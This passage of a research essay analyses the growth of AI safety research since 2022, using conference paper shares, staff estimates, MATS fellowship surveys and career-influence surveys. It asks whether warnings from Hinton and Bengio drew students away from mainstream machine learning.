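| Earlier commitment to safety | None, or the person starts sooner | None |
| Entry from another field | One more | None |
| Relabelling | One more on paper | One fewer on paper |
| Safety as a way into a company | One more, perhaps briefly | One fewer at first, possibly one more later |

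Ryan Kidd of MATS was a quantum physicist who discovered effective altruism during a doctorate and changed careers, according to *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Stories interview with him. His move therefore didn't take a researcher away from mainstream machine learning.

Efforts to recruit safety researchers can even bring people into mainstream machine learning. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Kidd, helped run recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, this person quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities (making models more powerful) at OpenAI.

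### Safety's share of conference papers

If many people had moved from mainstream machine learning into safety, safety's share of machine learning papers should have risen. It has risen a lot at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the field's three main conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
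| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019 into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class covers misalignment and risks from the most advanced models, so it is close to the narrow definition that the fellowships use. The boundaries between the classes are fuzzy, and a different model or set of instructions would give somewhat different totals. This makes little difference to the overall trend, because the rise is large and the same model applied the same rules to every year.

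Safety papers increased 15.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, while all other papers increased 2.3-fold. If safety had kept its 2022 share, the 2025 conferences would have included about 118 safety papers. They included 744, so the excess is 626:

744 − 12,249 × (48 / 4,998) ≈ 626

Safety research grew enormously for its size, but those 626 papers were only about 5% of everything the conferences accepted that year. Even if everyone who wrote them would otherwise have written mainstream papers, mainstream machine learning still more than doubled in three years.

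It is unclear how much of the excess is due to diversion from mainstream machine learning. Some authors may have come from outside machine learning, and a few prolific groups can produce many papers without recruiting anyone. The series also leaves out rejected papers, so it would rise if reviewers came to favor safety research more.

Relabelling is harder to rule out. The classification used only titles and abstracts, where authors choose how to present their work. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are on interpretability and another 457 are on methods for training models to be aligned. Both topics also interest people who only want better products. From 2020 to 2022 the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. A group that spent those years fooling image classifiers could have switched to chatbots with much the same methods,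 and its later abstracts would sound more like AI safety.

The full list of papers is public, so someone could follow individual authors over time and check whether their methods and problems changed along with their vocabulary. If they did, that would be evidence of a real move rather than a new label for the same work.

### Too early for new doctoral students

The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, too early for the rise to have come from students who started a doctorate because of the warnings. A student moved by Hinton's warnings in May 2023 would have enrolled in autumn 2024, after NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year, had closed for submissions in May 2024. The student could not have contributed to any of that year's 370 safety papers as a doctoral student, and even a fast first project would probably have appeared no earlier than mid-2025.

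Almost everyone who wrote the 2024 papers must therefore have been in research already or have entered by a shorter route. Doctoral students and professors can change topic in months, and a fellow in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort could have finished a project by the May deadline. But fellowships are too small to explain the jump. MATS led more of the safety papers than any other organisation, but only 48 from 2019 to 2026.

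Some of the people who switched were no doubt students. A second-year doctoral student who dropped image recognition for interpretability in 2023 counts as diverted if they would otherwise have stayed. A professor making the same switch shows that interpretability had become more attractive, but not that new people were entering the field.

The 2023 papers are a fair baseline, since NeurIPS closed for submissions that year about two weeks after the news about Hinton broke. Safety's share had already risen by half in a year, from a very low level. New doctoral students could have contributed to the papers of late 2025 and 2026, when the share kept rising, but by less in each of those years than in 2024.

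### People employed in the field

Employment at AI safety organisations has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. *AI safety undervalues founders* also gives Kidd's figure of about 25% a year for the field's growth, but doesn't explain how it was calculated. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* finds that the number of technical safety organisations is growing by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

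The 21% growth figure is based on a list of 70 technical organisations, compiled using web searches and an AI research tool, and on estimates of each one's full-time staff from its website. The totals for earlier years seem to be sums of the current staff of every organisation that existed at the time. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers would then count from 2010, and Anthropic's 40 from 2021. The figure therefore reflects the founding of new organisations but not hiring by existing ones, and probably understates growth.

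Adding up the list in this way gives about 400 technical staff for 2022. The same author's estimate at the time was 300. Growth from 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025 gives a rate close to Kidd's:

(600 / 300)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 26% a year

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kidd supplied some of the data. The list also has mistakes, such as including Apart Research twice, once with ten staff and once with 40. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from a more thorough search. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the method misses people whose employers do not call themselves AI safety organisations.

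That omission probably explains most of the gap between staff and papers. The number of safety papers grew by about 150% a year from 2022 to 2025, and people at dedicated organisations cannot have become productive enough to write them all. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible connection to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one, or 16%. The true share is somewhat higher, since the search could miss a credit deep in an appendix. Still, most safety papers now seem to come from ordinary university departments and companies, where researchers can easily relabel their work or change topic, and which the fellowships' records don't cover.

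There is little evidence from staff numbers that safety organisations are growing faster than the rest of AI. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year, based on the number of machine learning papers and on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000. OpenAI's headcount is a poor measure of research growth because many of its employees work in sales or support. But the number of papers accepted at the three conferences grew by about 35% a year between 2022 and 2025, also faster than the safety organisations' staff.

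### Ages, degrees and what fellows would have done instead

Most data on individuals come from MATS, whose fellows are older than one might expect of people starting out. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow was 27 and the oldest in the last cohort was between 55 and 60. About 20% had no bachelor's degree, and about 15% had a doctorate.

A 27-year-old fellow would have been 24 or 25 when Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings, an age when many people choose a doctoral topic or a first serious job. The warnings could easily have changed their plans. But many fellows had left university before they joined. Students made up about 30% of the summer 2023 cohort, according to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, and 48% of the next cohort, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

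MATS told applicants for winter 2023–24 that its ideal candidate had done research at postgraduate level in a subject such as computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. It publishes its fellows' levels of education, but no breakdown by subject seems to be public, so a physicist and a machine learning student with master's degrees would look the same in its figures. That makes it hard to tell how many fellows would otherwise have entered mainstream machine learning and how many came from other fields.

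Fellows' own accounts of their alternatives are more useful. MATS asked both cohorts what they would have done without the programme.

| Alternative to MATS | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 50% | 24% (alignment, no mentor) |
| Job at a technology company | 41% | 21% (not in alignment) |
| Learning new skills alone | 46% | – |
| Alignment research with a mentor | – | 13% |
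| Taking classes | – | 13% |

The apparent drop in technology jobs from 41% to 21% is probably an effect of the questionnaire. In summer, fellows could choose several answers. In winter, MATS told them to pick the category that best described their most likely alternative. (The summary of the winter report says that they could choose more than one, but its four figures add up to only 71%.)

The winter answers are therefore easier to interpret. At least 37% of fellows expected to do alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor. Another 21%, or about 13 people, would have had a technology job outside alignment, but only some of those jobs would have been in machine learning. One fellow described working as a machine learning research engineer, and another described an ordinary software development job. In summer, one fellow would have worked on a pure mathematics thesis and another would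 have supported capabilities research. For the few months of the winter program, MATS probably drew less than a quarter of its fellows directly from mainstream machine learning, though some of those who would have taken classes may also have been heading there.

However, this measures only diversion by MATS itself. Fellows had to imagine a world without MATS, not one in which they had never become interested in AI safety. A fellow who would otherwise have done alignment research alone might have been heading for a machine learning career until something else changed their plans a year earlier, and the survey would not count that person as diverted. Some who answered that they would have taken a technology job might have spent only the summer there and then applied to MATS again, in which case the programme only brought their move forward.

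Of the 342 people who took an introductory alignment course in early 2022, 18 were already working on AI safety roughly full-time, and 123 were doing so two years later. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had at least some interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and only 20 had expressed none. The organisers believe that most of those 20 would not otherwise be in the field. Everyone on the course applied before ChatGPT existed, when the subject was harder to find, so a course today may attract a larger share of people with no plans to work on AI safety.

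### Do newer fellows care about AI risk?

If fellowships increasingly attract people who mainly want careers in machine learning, some of the growth in applications may not reflect demand for safety research. Kidd and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued about this in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, apparently in late 2025.

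Habryka thought it obvious that the quality of the median MATS fellow had fallen over the last few cohorts. He thought half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk" by the end of the programme. They might be better machine learning researchers than earlier fellows, but he thought they would contribute less to the field. His explanation was that AI companies offer some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs in the world, so a programme that leads to those jobs will attract people who want them.

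Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had improved, and that it was wrong to say half the fellows could not explain the risk. Fellows did spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they had three years earlier. Kidd thought this was good, because most mentors want people who can do research and believe strategic judgement can come later. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows took part.

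The falling acceptance rate, which Kidd also mentioned, is weak evidence for either side. It would fall if more excellent people applied, but also if more people applied to improve their CVs. Low attendance at strategy workshops is also ambiguous. One commenter pointed out that fellows have to compete for funding to extend their projects and might feel they don't have time to attend, though Kidd answered that 75% had received an extension in the last programme.

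Mentor ratings would be better evidence. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for four consecutive cohorts. The first three are flat, which doesn't support Kidd's claim of steady improvement, at least since summer 2024, or Habryka's claim of steady decline. The rise in the fourth is small enough to be chance, and that cohort had not finished when Kidd and Habryka were arguing.

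The ratings combine subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS could in principle check whether commitment had fallen while skill rose, but mentors who like a fellow tend to give high marks for everything. MATS found that a single factor, roughly overall quality, accounted for 60–70% of the variation. Mentors also change from cohort to cohort, and Habryka suspected that the newer ones mostly want machine learning skill. If so, their ratings could stay level while fellows' concern about AI risk declined.

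Coding scores are even less informative. Across several cohorts, MATS found that they predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, partly because admission narrows the range of scores. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of the applicants who took the test. Even so, a rise in the average score would mainly show that MATS was selecting better programmers.

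The most useful account may come from someone who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025. They thought quality had declined slightly, and they met some fellows in the later cohort who seemed never to have thought about existential risk. But most were very concerned about it, and in an informal poll a significant minority said they had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. In a separate post, the same person wrote that people with a deep conviction about the danger were the exception in both cohorts. This suggests less of a change than Habryka described, although it is one person's impression.

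MATS has tried to measure applicants' motives. On its summer 2026 form, it asked them to rank AI risks and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in made almost no difference.

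Selection favours people who share MATS's view of the risks, mostly because the others tend to drop out before mentors see them. But the score measures knowledge better than concern. An applicant who wants a job at Anthropic can learn the expected order from an introductory course, and MATS tells applicants that it wants people committed to alignment, "not just a general career in AI". Chris Ackerman argued for stricter filtering in an internal memo, so outside critics are not the only ones worried.

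Even if Habryka is right about the trend, the people who care most about AI risk may not have lost interest. Another commenter suggested that the early cohorts had used up the supply of people with a long-standing commitment. Suppose there are 100 such people, and none join them later. If a cohort of 30 takes 25 of them and the next cohort, of 60, takes 40, then 35 are left for a cohort of 100. Their share of each cohort falls from 83% to 67% to 35%, even though nobody's views have changed and the programme would still admit them all.

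The remaining places go to people newer to the subject. Those who are good at machine learning but know little about AI risk may well have been heading for mainstream jobs. Habryka's complaint, if accurate, is therefore modest evidence that diversion from mainstream machine learning has increased. But the same people could be using a safety fellowship to get into an AI company, and might then return to mainstream work.

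So far, few alumni of safety fellowships seem to have returned to mainstream machine learning. Richards (2024) surveyed alumni of the first four MATS programmes, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were working on alignment and only one was working on capabilities. Kidd later estimated that about 2% of all MATS alumni worked on capabilities at the leading AI companies, while 22% did safety work at for-profit companies. By a rough count, about 30 of some 650 alumni of nine fellowships worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

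Those figures may be too low. People who left the field are less likely to answer a survey about it, and MATS's longer-term career data reportedly show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 80% work in safety, that ratio would put about 10% in capabilities rather than 2%, though some of those alumni may work outside the leading companies.

In an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 (MATS, 2026), 30 respondents said the programme had helped them by strengthening their CV, almost as many as the 32 who named better research or technical skills. This hints at career motives, but the survey does not show whether they wanted the stronger CV for safety jobs. Its employer figures do not help, because they imply that about 86 of 106 respondents worked at leading AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with Kidd's figure of 22% in for-profit safety work.

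Someone who joined a fellowship mainly to advance their career may have no reason to leave safety research afterwards, since AI companies pay well for it. If they would otherwise have taken a job in mainstream machine learning, they count as diverted from it for as long as they stay in safety research, whether or not they worry about AI.

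## What people who entered the field say influenced them

Several surveys have asked people in AI safety what brought them into the field. The most useful is from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which in 2023 asked 329 people to list the four things that had most influenced their careers. Many named university groups or the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. No senior machine learning professor appears in the published results, but the survey was too early to measure much of the influence of that year's warnings about AI.

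### The 2023 survey

The respondents worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks such as those from advanced AI. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy gave them no list of options for this question, and some wrote answers like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Its staff sorted the answers into groups by hand. Asya Bergal published the most common ones in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

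| Influence | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (not defined) | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
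| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Ten other items, including MATS | 5–7 each | 2% each |

The academics in the table are philosophers. Singer, MacAskill, Bostrom and Ord all wrote books for general readers about ethics or the future of humanity. Before 2023, people seem to have come to AI safety largely through arguments about how to do the most good, which mostly came from outside machine learning.

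Hinton and Bengio's absence from the survey results would be expected even if they later drew in thousands of students. Bergal notes that the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and Hinton's warnings made the news in May 2023. Few people could have heard the warnings, changed careers and come to the foundation's attention within the year.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, is a fairer test because respondents had had time to be influenced by *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers about the danger of losing control of AI. His absence suggests that in those years a machine learning professor's warning was rarely one of people's main reasons for entering the field, though Russell never had nearly as much press coverage as Hinton.

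The table also lists no item that fewer than five people named. Even if it includes every item above that cutoff, Hinton, Bengio and Russell could each have had four mentions, equalling Bostrom's total between them, without appearing in it. At four answers each, 329 people could have given 1,316 answers, but the items in the table add up to 426, about a third. Some people surely gave fewer than four answers, or two that fell into the same group, but many of the unlisted answers could still be names that only a few people gave.

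The results also depend on who answered. Open Philanthropy found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, and 60% of them listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal warns that respondents may have had the foundation's grantees in mind because the foundation was asking. A doctoral student who switched to safety research in an ordinary computer science department, without joining a group or a fellowship, was unlikely to receive the survey. Such departments now seem to produce a large share of safety papers, and a senior professor's opinion may well influence students there more than a student club does.

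### The 2020 survey and the delay before people are noticed

Open Philanthropy had run a similar survey between September and November 2020, aimed at people with promising careers in work on the long-term future, including AI safety, biosecurity and efforts to recruit others. It sent 242 invitations and offered $200 for completing a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. 217 people answered.

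This time the foundation asked about 34 organisations, pieces of writing and groups by name. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit for helping respondents have more impact, writing 20–30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. A separate question also let respondents credit people they had dealt with directly, such as an adviser or a friend, and those people received about 30%. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer were the writers who scored well on every measure. These categories had no obvious place for a professor whom respondents knew only from the news.

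Eli Rose, who ran the survey, estimated that two to four years often passed between a person first hearing about effective altruism or related ideas and becoming involved enough for the foundation's advisers to recommend them. At that pace, someone first alarmed by Hinton's warnings in May 2023 would show up in a survey like this between mid-2025 and mid-2027. Bergal's 2026 article mentions only the 2020 and 2023 surveys.

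Both surveys also mostly cover people who entered the field. Open Philanthropy did not set out to question people who heard the same arguments, went to the same group meetings and then took a job in mainstream machine learning, so the answers cannot show how often any of these influences led someone into AI safety.

### How much the answer depends on who asks

80,000 Hours appears in three surveys, with very different results.

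In a 2022 survey, 80,000 Hours asked its own users which resource related to effective altruism had most influenced their careers. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports how the organisation did in the 2024 EA Survey, a general survey of people interested in effective altruism.

| Survey | Question | Share naming 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' users, 2022 | Most influential resource | 61% |
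| EA Survey, 2024 | Important for getting involved in effective altruism | 59% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Top four influences, with no options given | 20% |

Bias does not explain the whole gap, because the three groups of respondents differ and were asked different questions. For example, respondents to the EA Survey could tick as many options as they liked, which raises every share. But some had come to that survey through 80,000 Hours, and without them the 59% falls to 53%. People tend to credit whoever is asking, or whoever sent them. The surveys come from organisations that recruit people, advise them or study effective altruism, so respondents have had ample opportunity to name groups, websites and conferences, but nobody is known to have asked entrants directly about Hinton or Bengio.

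### Later surveys and testimony

The 2024 EA Survey is more recent than the foundation's survey, but it asked how people got involved in effective altruism rather than AI safety. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people reached AI safety through effective altruism, while now they more often come across the field directly. A student who started worrying about AI after reading an interview with Hinton and then applied to MATS may have had no reason to fill in the EA Survey.

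Applications for career advice from 80,000 Hours are indirect evidence of timing. They rose 158%, from 2,193 in 2021 to 5,663 in 2022, then 40% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, so the largest increase came before the warnings. But the organisation's costs almost doubled in 2022, and it later spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorships in two and a half years, so the numbers reflect its own efforts as well as outside events. It also advised people on problems other than AI throughout this period.

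The fellowships could collect better evidence of what influenced people, because they can question thousands of applicants. MATS surveyed 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but asked what the fellowship had done for them. Besides skills and a stronger CV, 24 people named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. These answers are about what happened after people had decided to apply.

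The summer 2026 MATS application form asked which AI safety courses and programmes applicants had taken part in, but a bug made many of the detailed answers unreliable. The form showed the detailed questions about courses to people who ticked "research program", and vice versa. It also asked how long applicants had been engaged with AI safety or security, and 1,235 of them gave an answer that MATS could turn into a number. MATS used those answers only to predict who would do well, but it could easily convert them to starting dates and check whether unusually many applicants became interested in the months after May 2023. The check would miss people who became interested then but gave up before 2026, and the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier would make any increase harder to interpret.

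Older surveys have similar gaps. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers a survey that AI Safety Support ran in early 2021. In the comments, someone who helped run it guesses from the timing of responses that half of the respondents came from the audience of the YouTuber Rob Miles. The organisers of Alignment Jams, a series of research events, say in the same comments that they asked 70 people, in effect, "what converted you". They offered to share the results privately, and no public version is known.

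Kairos said that recent events had triggered many people's interest and gave Claude Mythos as its example. This is the closest thing to recent testimony from a large number of applicants, but Kairos doesn't say how many of them gave that answer.

Bergal asked nine people doing work that seemed especially valuable how they had come to it, and none of the published accounts mentions Hinton or Bengio. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the subject at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He then took a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. His interest in safety came before his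 machine learning training, although his academic record suggests the opposite order.

Many of the nine became involved in 2022 or earlier, and Bergal admits to cherry-picking them to some extent, so their not mentioning the 2023 warnings is only weak evidence that the warnings had little influence. Joseph Kostousov, a student in the Toronto group, does mention Hinton, but had already learned about the problem in high school. Hinton or Bengio must have influenced some of the thousands who have applied to fellowships since 2023, but no published count is known.

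### Do warnings change minds?

In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers have since used the statement as a survey question.

In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked Harvard undergraduates in April 2024 whether they agreed with a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. About 40% of the 273 who passed a reading check agreed. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree, though they may already have been more worried before taking the class. These students are also the most likely to enter machine learning. When asked for their biggest concerns about generative AI, 44 people wrote about job losses and only nine about extinction.

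About 55% of the students said that generative AI had changed how they thought about their future careers, and roughly 45% feared that it would harm their plans. They were not asked about Hinton, Bengio or careers in AI safety. A student could have turned to AI safety because of ChatGPT, whether or not anyone had warned them about AI.

A more direct test of persuasion took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, at a public event based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Nate Soares, co-author of the book and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and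 89 answered the same questions about their views before and after the event.

| Measure (89 people) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimated chance of extinction or similar disaster | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Median estimate (midpoint of range) | 50% | 70% |
| Agree with the 2023 statement | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Agreement could hardly rise, since only about six people did not already agree. On the risk estimate, 29 people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change. The 15 people who knew little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. If the same holds for news stories, Hinton's warnings would have had the most effect on students who had never thought about the danger, and little on those already in a safety group.

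Only 13 of the 89 participants were students: nine graduate or professional students or postdocs, and four undergraduates. Kestin and Soares give no separate result for students. They found no significant difference between the 25 people from universities, including staff, and everyone else, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. The second survey came straight after the event, when some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and it did not ask about careers. Soares is a long-standing critic of AI development rather than a celebrated machine learning researcher, so the results cannot show what Hinton's reputation adds to an argument.

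Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a design better suited to that question. Field asked 111 people with machine learning experience to rate nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One text was by Russell, and another was a news article that did not mention extinction. But with about 28 readers per text, the study could reliably detect only large differences between the texts. The texts also make different arguments, so any difference in their effects could come from the argument or from the author's fame. A study could separate the two by giving everyone the same text, attributed to Hinton for half of them and to an unknown researcher for the rest.

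In Field's first round of answers, before respondents had read anything, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet a third of the sample had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People can agree that the risks deserve concern without knowing enough about them to choose a research project.

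In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and discussed two arguments with them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Only 39% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*.

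Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them to ask what had come of the interview, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15%, or about 12 people, said it had led them to take any new action at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so what people say they want to work on may be a poor guide to what they do even a few months later.

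There was no comparison group, and a "new action" need not be a change of research topic. An hour's private conversation is also far more intensive than a newspaper article, but the news reaches many more people. If 50,000 machine learning students heard about Hinton's warnings and one in 200 of them changed direction, that would be 250 people, more than half the number who applied to MATS in summer 2023. None of these surveys could detect an effect that small.

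### Influences that people don't mention

A warning from a famous researcher could also bring people into the field without being their main reason for joining. It might reassure a student's parents. It might also persuade a professor to supervise a safety thesis, and the student would then remember the professor as the influence.

Surveys that ask people what influenced them can miss indirect influences. For example, a university group's course might interest 300 students. In an ordinary year, 100 of them apply for fellowships and 200 drop the subject, many because their professors call it science fiction. After Hinton and Bengio speak out about AI risk, the professors stop saying this, and 200 students apply. Asked for their four main influences, all 200 name the group, and perhaps a friend, a book and a mentor. Hinton and Bengio would not appear in the survey results, although half of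 the applicants would not have applied without them.

Some of Bergal's nine accounts describe help of this kind from people close to the respondent. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research thought that being around smart people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for taking the idea seriously. Hobbhahn had worried about money and a stable career until he received a personal grant, after which "there was no excuse anymore". People can evidently recall what removed an obstacle, at least when asked at length. They may find it harder to notice that a department had become more open to the subject before they arrived.

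Established researchers may need something more practical. Those Gates interviewed wanted to know which alignment problems were close to their current interests and skills. A computer vision researcher might start to take the subject seriously because of Bengio, find a suitable interpretability problem a year later, and cite that problem as the reason for switching.

Self-reports can also overstate an influence. An applicant who has worried about AI since reading science fiction at 15 may well cite Geoffrey Hinton instead, because citing a Nobel laureate makes the worry sound respectable.

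Asking entrants whether they had heard Hinton's warnings about AI would not help much, since nearly every machine learning student probably has. Their answers would need to be compared with those of students who stayed in mainstream machine learning. If 95% of entrants and 94% of the others had heard the warnings, hearing them could hardly explain who moved into safety research. Researchers could learn more by asking first-year machine learning students, before most of them choose a topic, whose opinions on AI they trust and whether their professors take safety seriously. They could then see which of those students go into safety research.

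## Did prominent academics draw students in?

Hinton and Bengio have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI many times since 2023. Most of these statements were warnings, but Hinton used one to ask young researchers to work on AI safety, and Bengio used another to launch an organisation that would hire them. In the same period, other academics of similar standing told students that the fear of extinction was misplaced.

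### The public record

The first of the 2023 endorsements was an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter also called for public funding of technical AI safety research. It had 31,810 signatories, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Students who followed the news may not have connected the letter with academics. For example, *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) introduced it with Elon Musk's name.

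Hinton did not sign that letter. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported on 2 May that he had left Google and wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before expanding it further. DW also highlighted his worry about convincing hoaxes, a worry that might lead a student to work on detecting fake images rather than on alignment.

Hinton and Bengio both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk on 30 May 2023. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists ahead of the professors. That October, Hinton, Bengio and 22 others asked governments and large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the University of Toronto reported after Hinton gave a talk there the same week.

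Hinton made his most direct appeal to students on 8 October 2024, the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he urges many of the most talented young researchers to work on AI safety and wants governments to make large companies supply the computing power for it. He repeated the call for urgent research in his *Banquet speech* at the prize ceremony that December.

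Bengio started LawZero, a nonprofit that announced itself on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers working on AI systems that are safe by design (LawZero, 2025). By January 2026 he was telling Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin". Hinton continued to warn about AI, and addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026 (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). A month later he shared a stage in Toronto with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (Shivaune Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia).

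Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has never accepted the danger. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Andrew Ng, whose online courses have introduced many students to machine learning, called the arguments for extinction "frustratingly vague" in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, apparently from 2023. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, said that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term and that its dominance in public debate was harming young people (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

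### The argument

The claim that Hinton and Bengio drew students away from mainstream machine learning needs four premises:

1. Students heard the endorsements.
2. Hearing them changed what students believed about AI risk, or what they felt free to say about it.
3. This changed what they applied for.
4. They would otherwise have entered mainstream machine learning.

Hinton drew a student into AI safety only if that student heard him, believed him, applied to a program such as MATS, and had not already planned to apply.

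Many students almost certainly heard these warnings. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) criticised the May statement but still called 2023 the year in which extinction risk from AI "went mainstream". They pointed to mentions by the British prime minister's office and in a White House document. After Hinton won the Nobel Prize, strangers asked him for selfies and a flight attendant announced his presence over the intercom, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*. But this evidence comes from North America and Britain, and more than three-quarters of applications to American computing doctorates come from abroad. Nobody seems to have asked students in India or China what they heard. Anyone who follows AI closely enough to know Hinton's opinion probably also knows LeCun's opposing one.

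It is harder to show that the endorsements changed beliefs. In Severin Field's reading experiment, participants found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing of the four, perhaps partly because of his standing. But no text changed their beliefs by more than chance could explain, and only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading. Opinion polls are also weak evidence, because people can agree with a statement without knowing or caring who signed it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. The statement's press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, so much of the worry predated the statement.

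Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43% of the younger people and 28% of the older ones said other problems were more important, often naming climate change. Someone with this view could respect Hinton and still prefer to build climate models.

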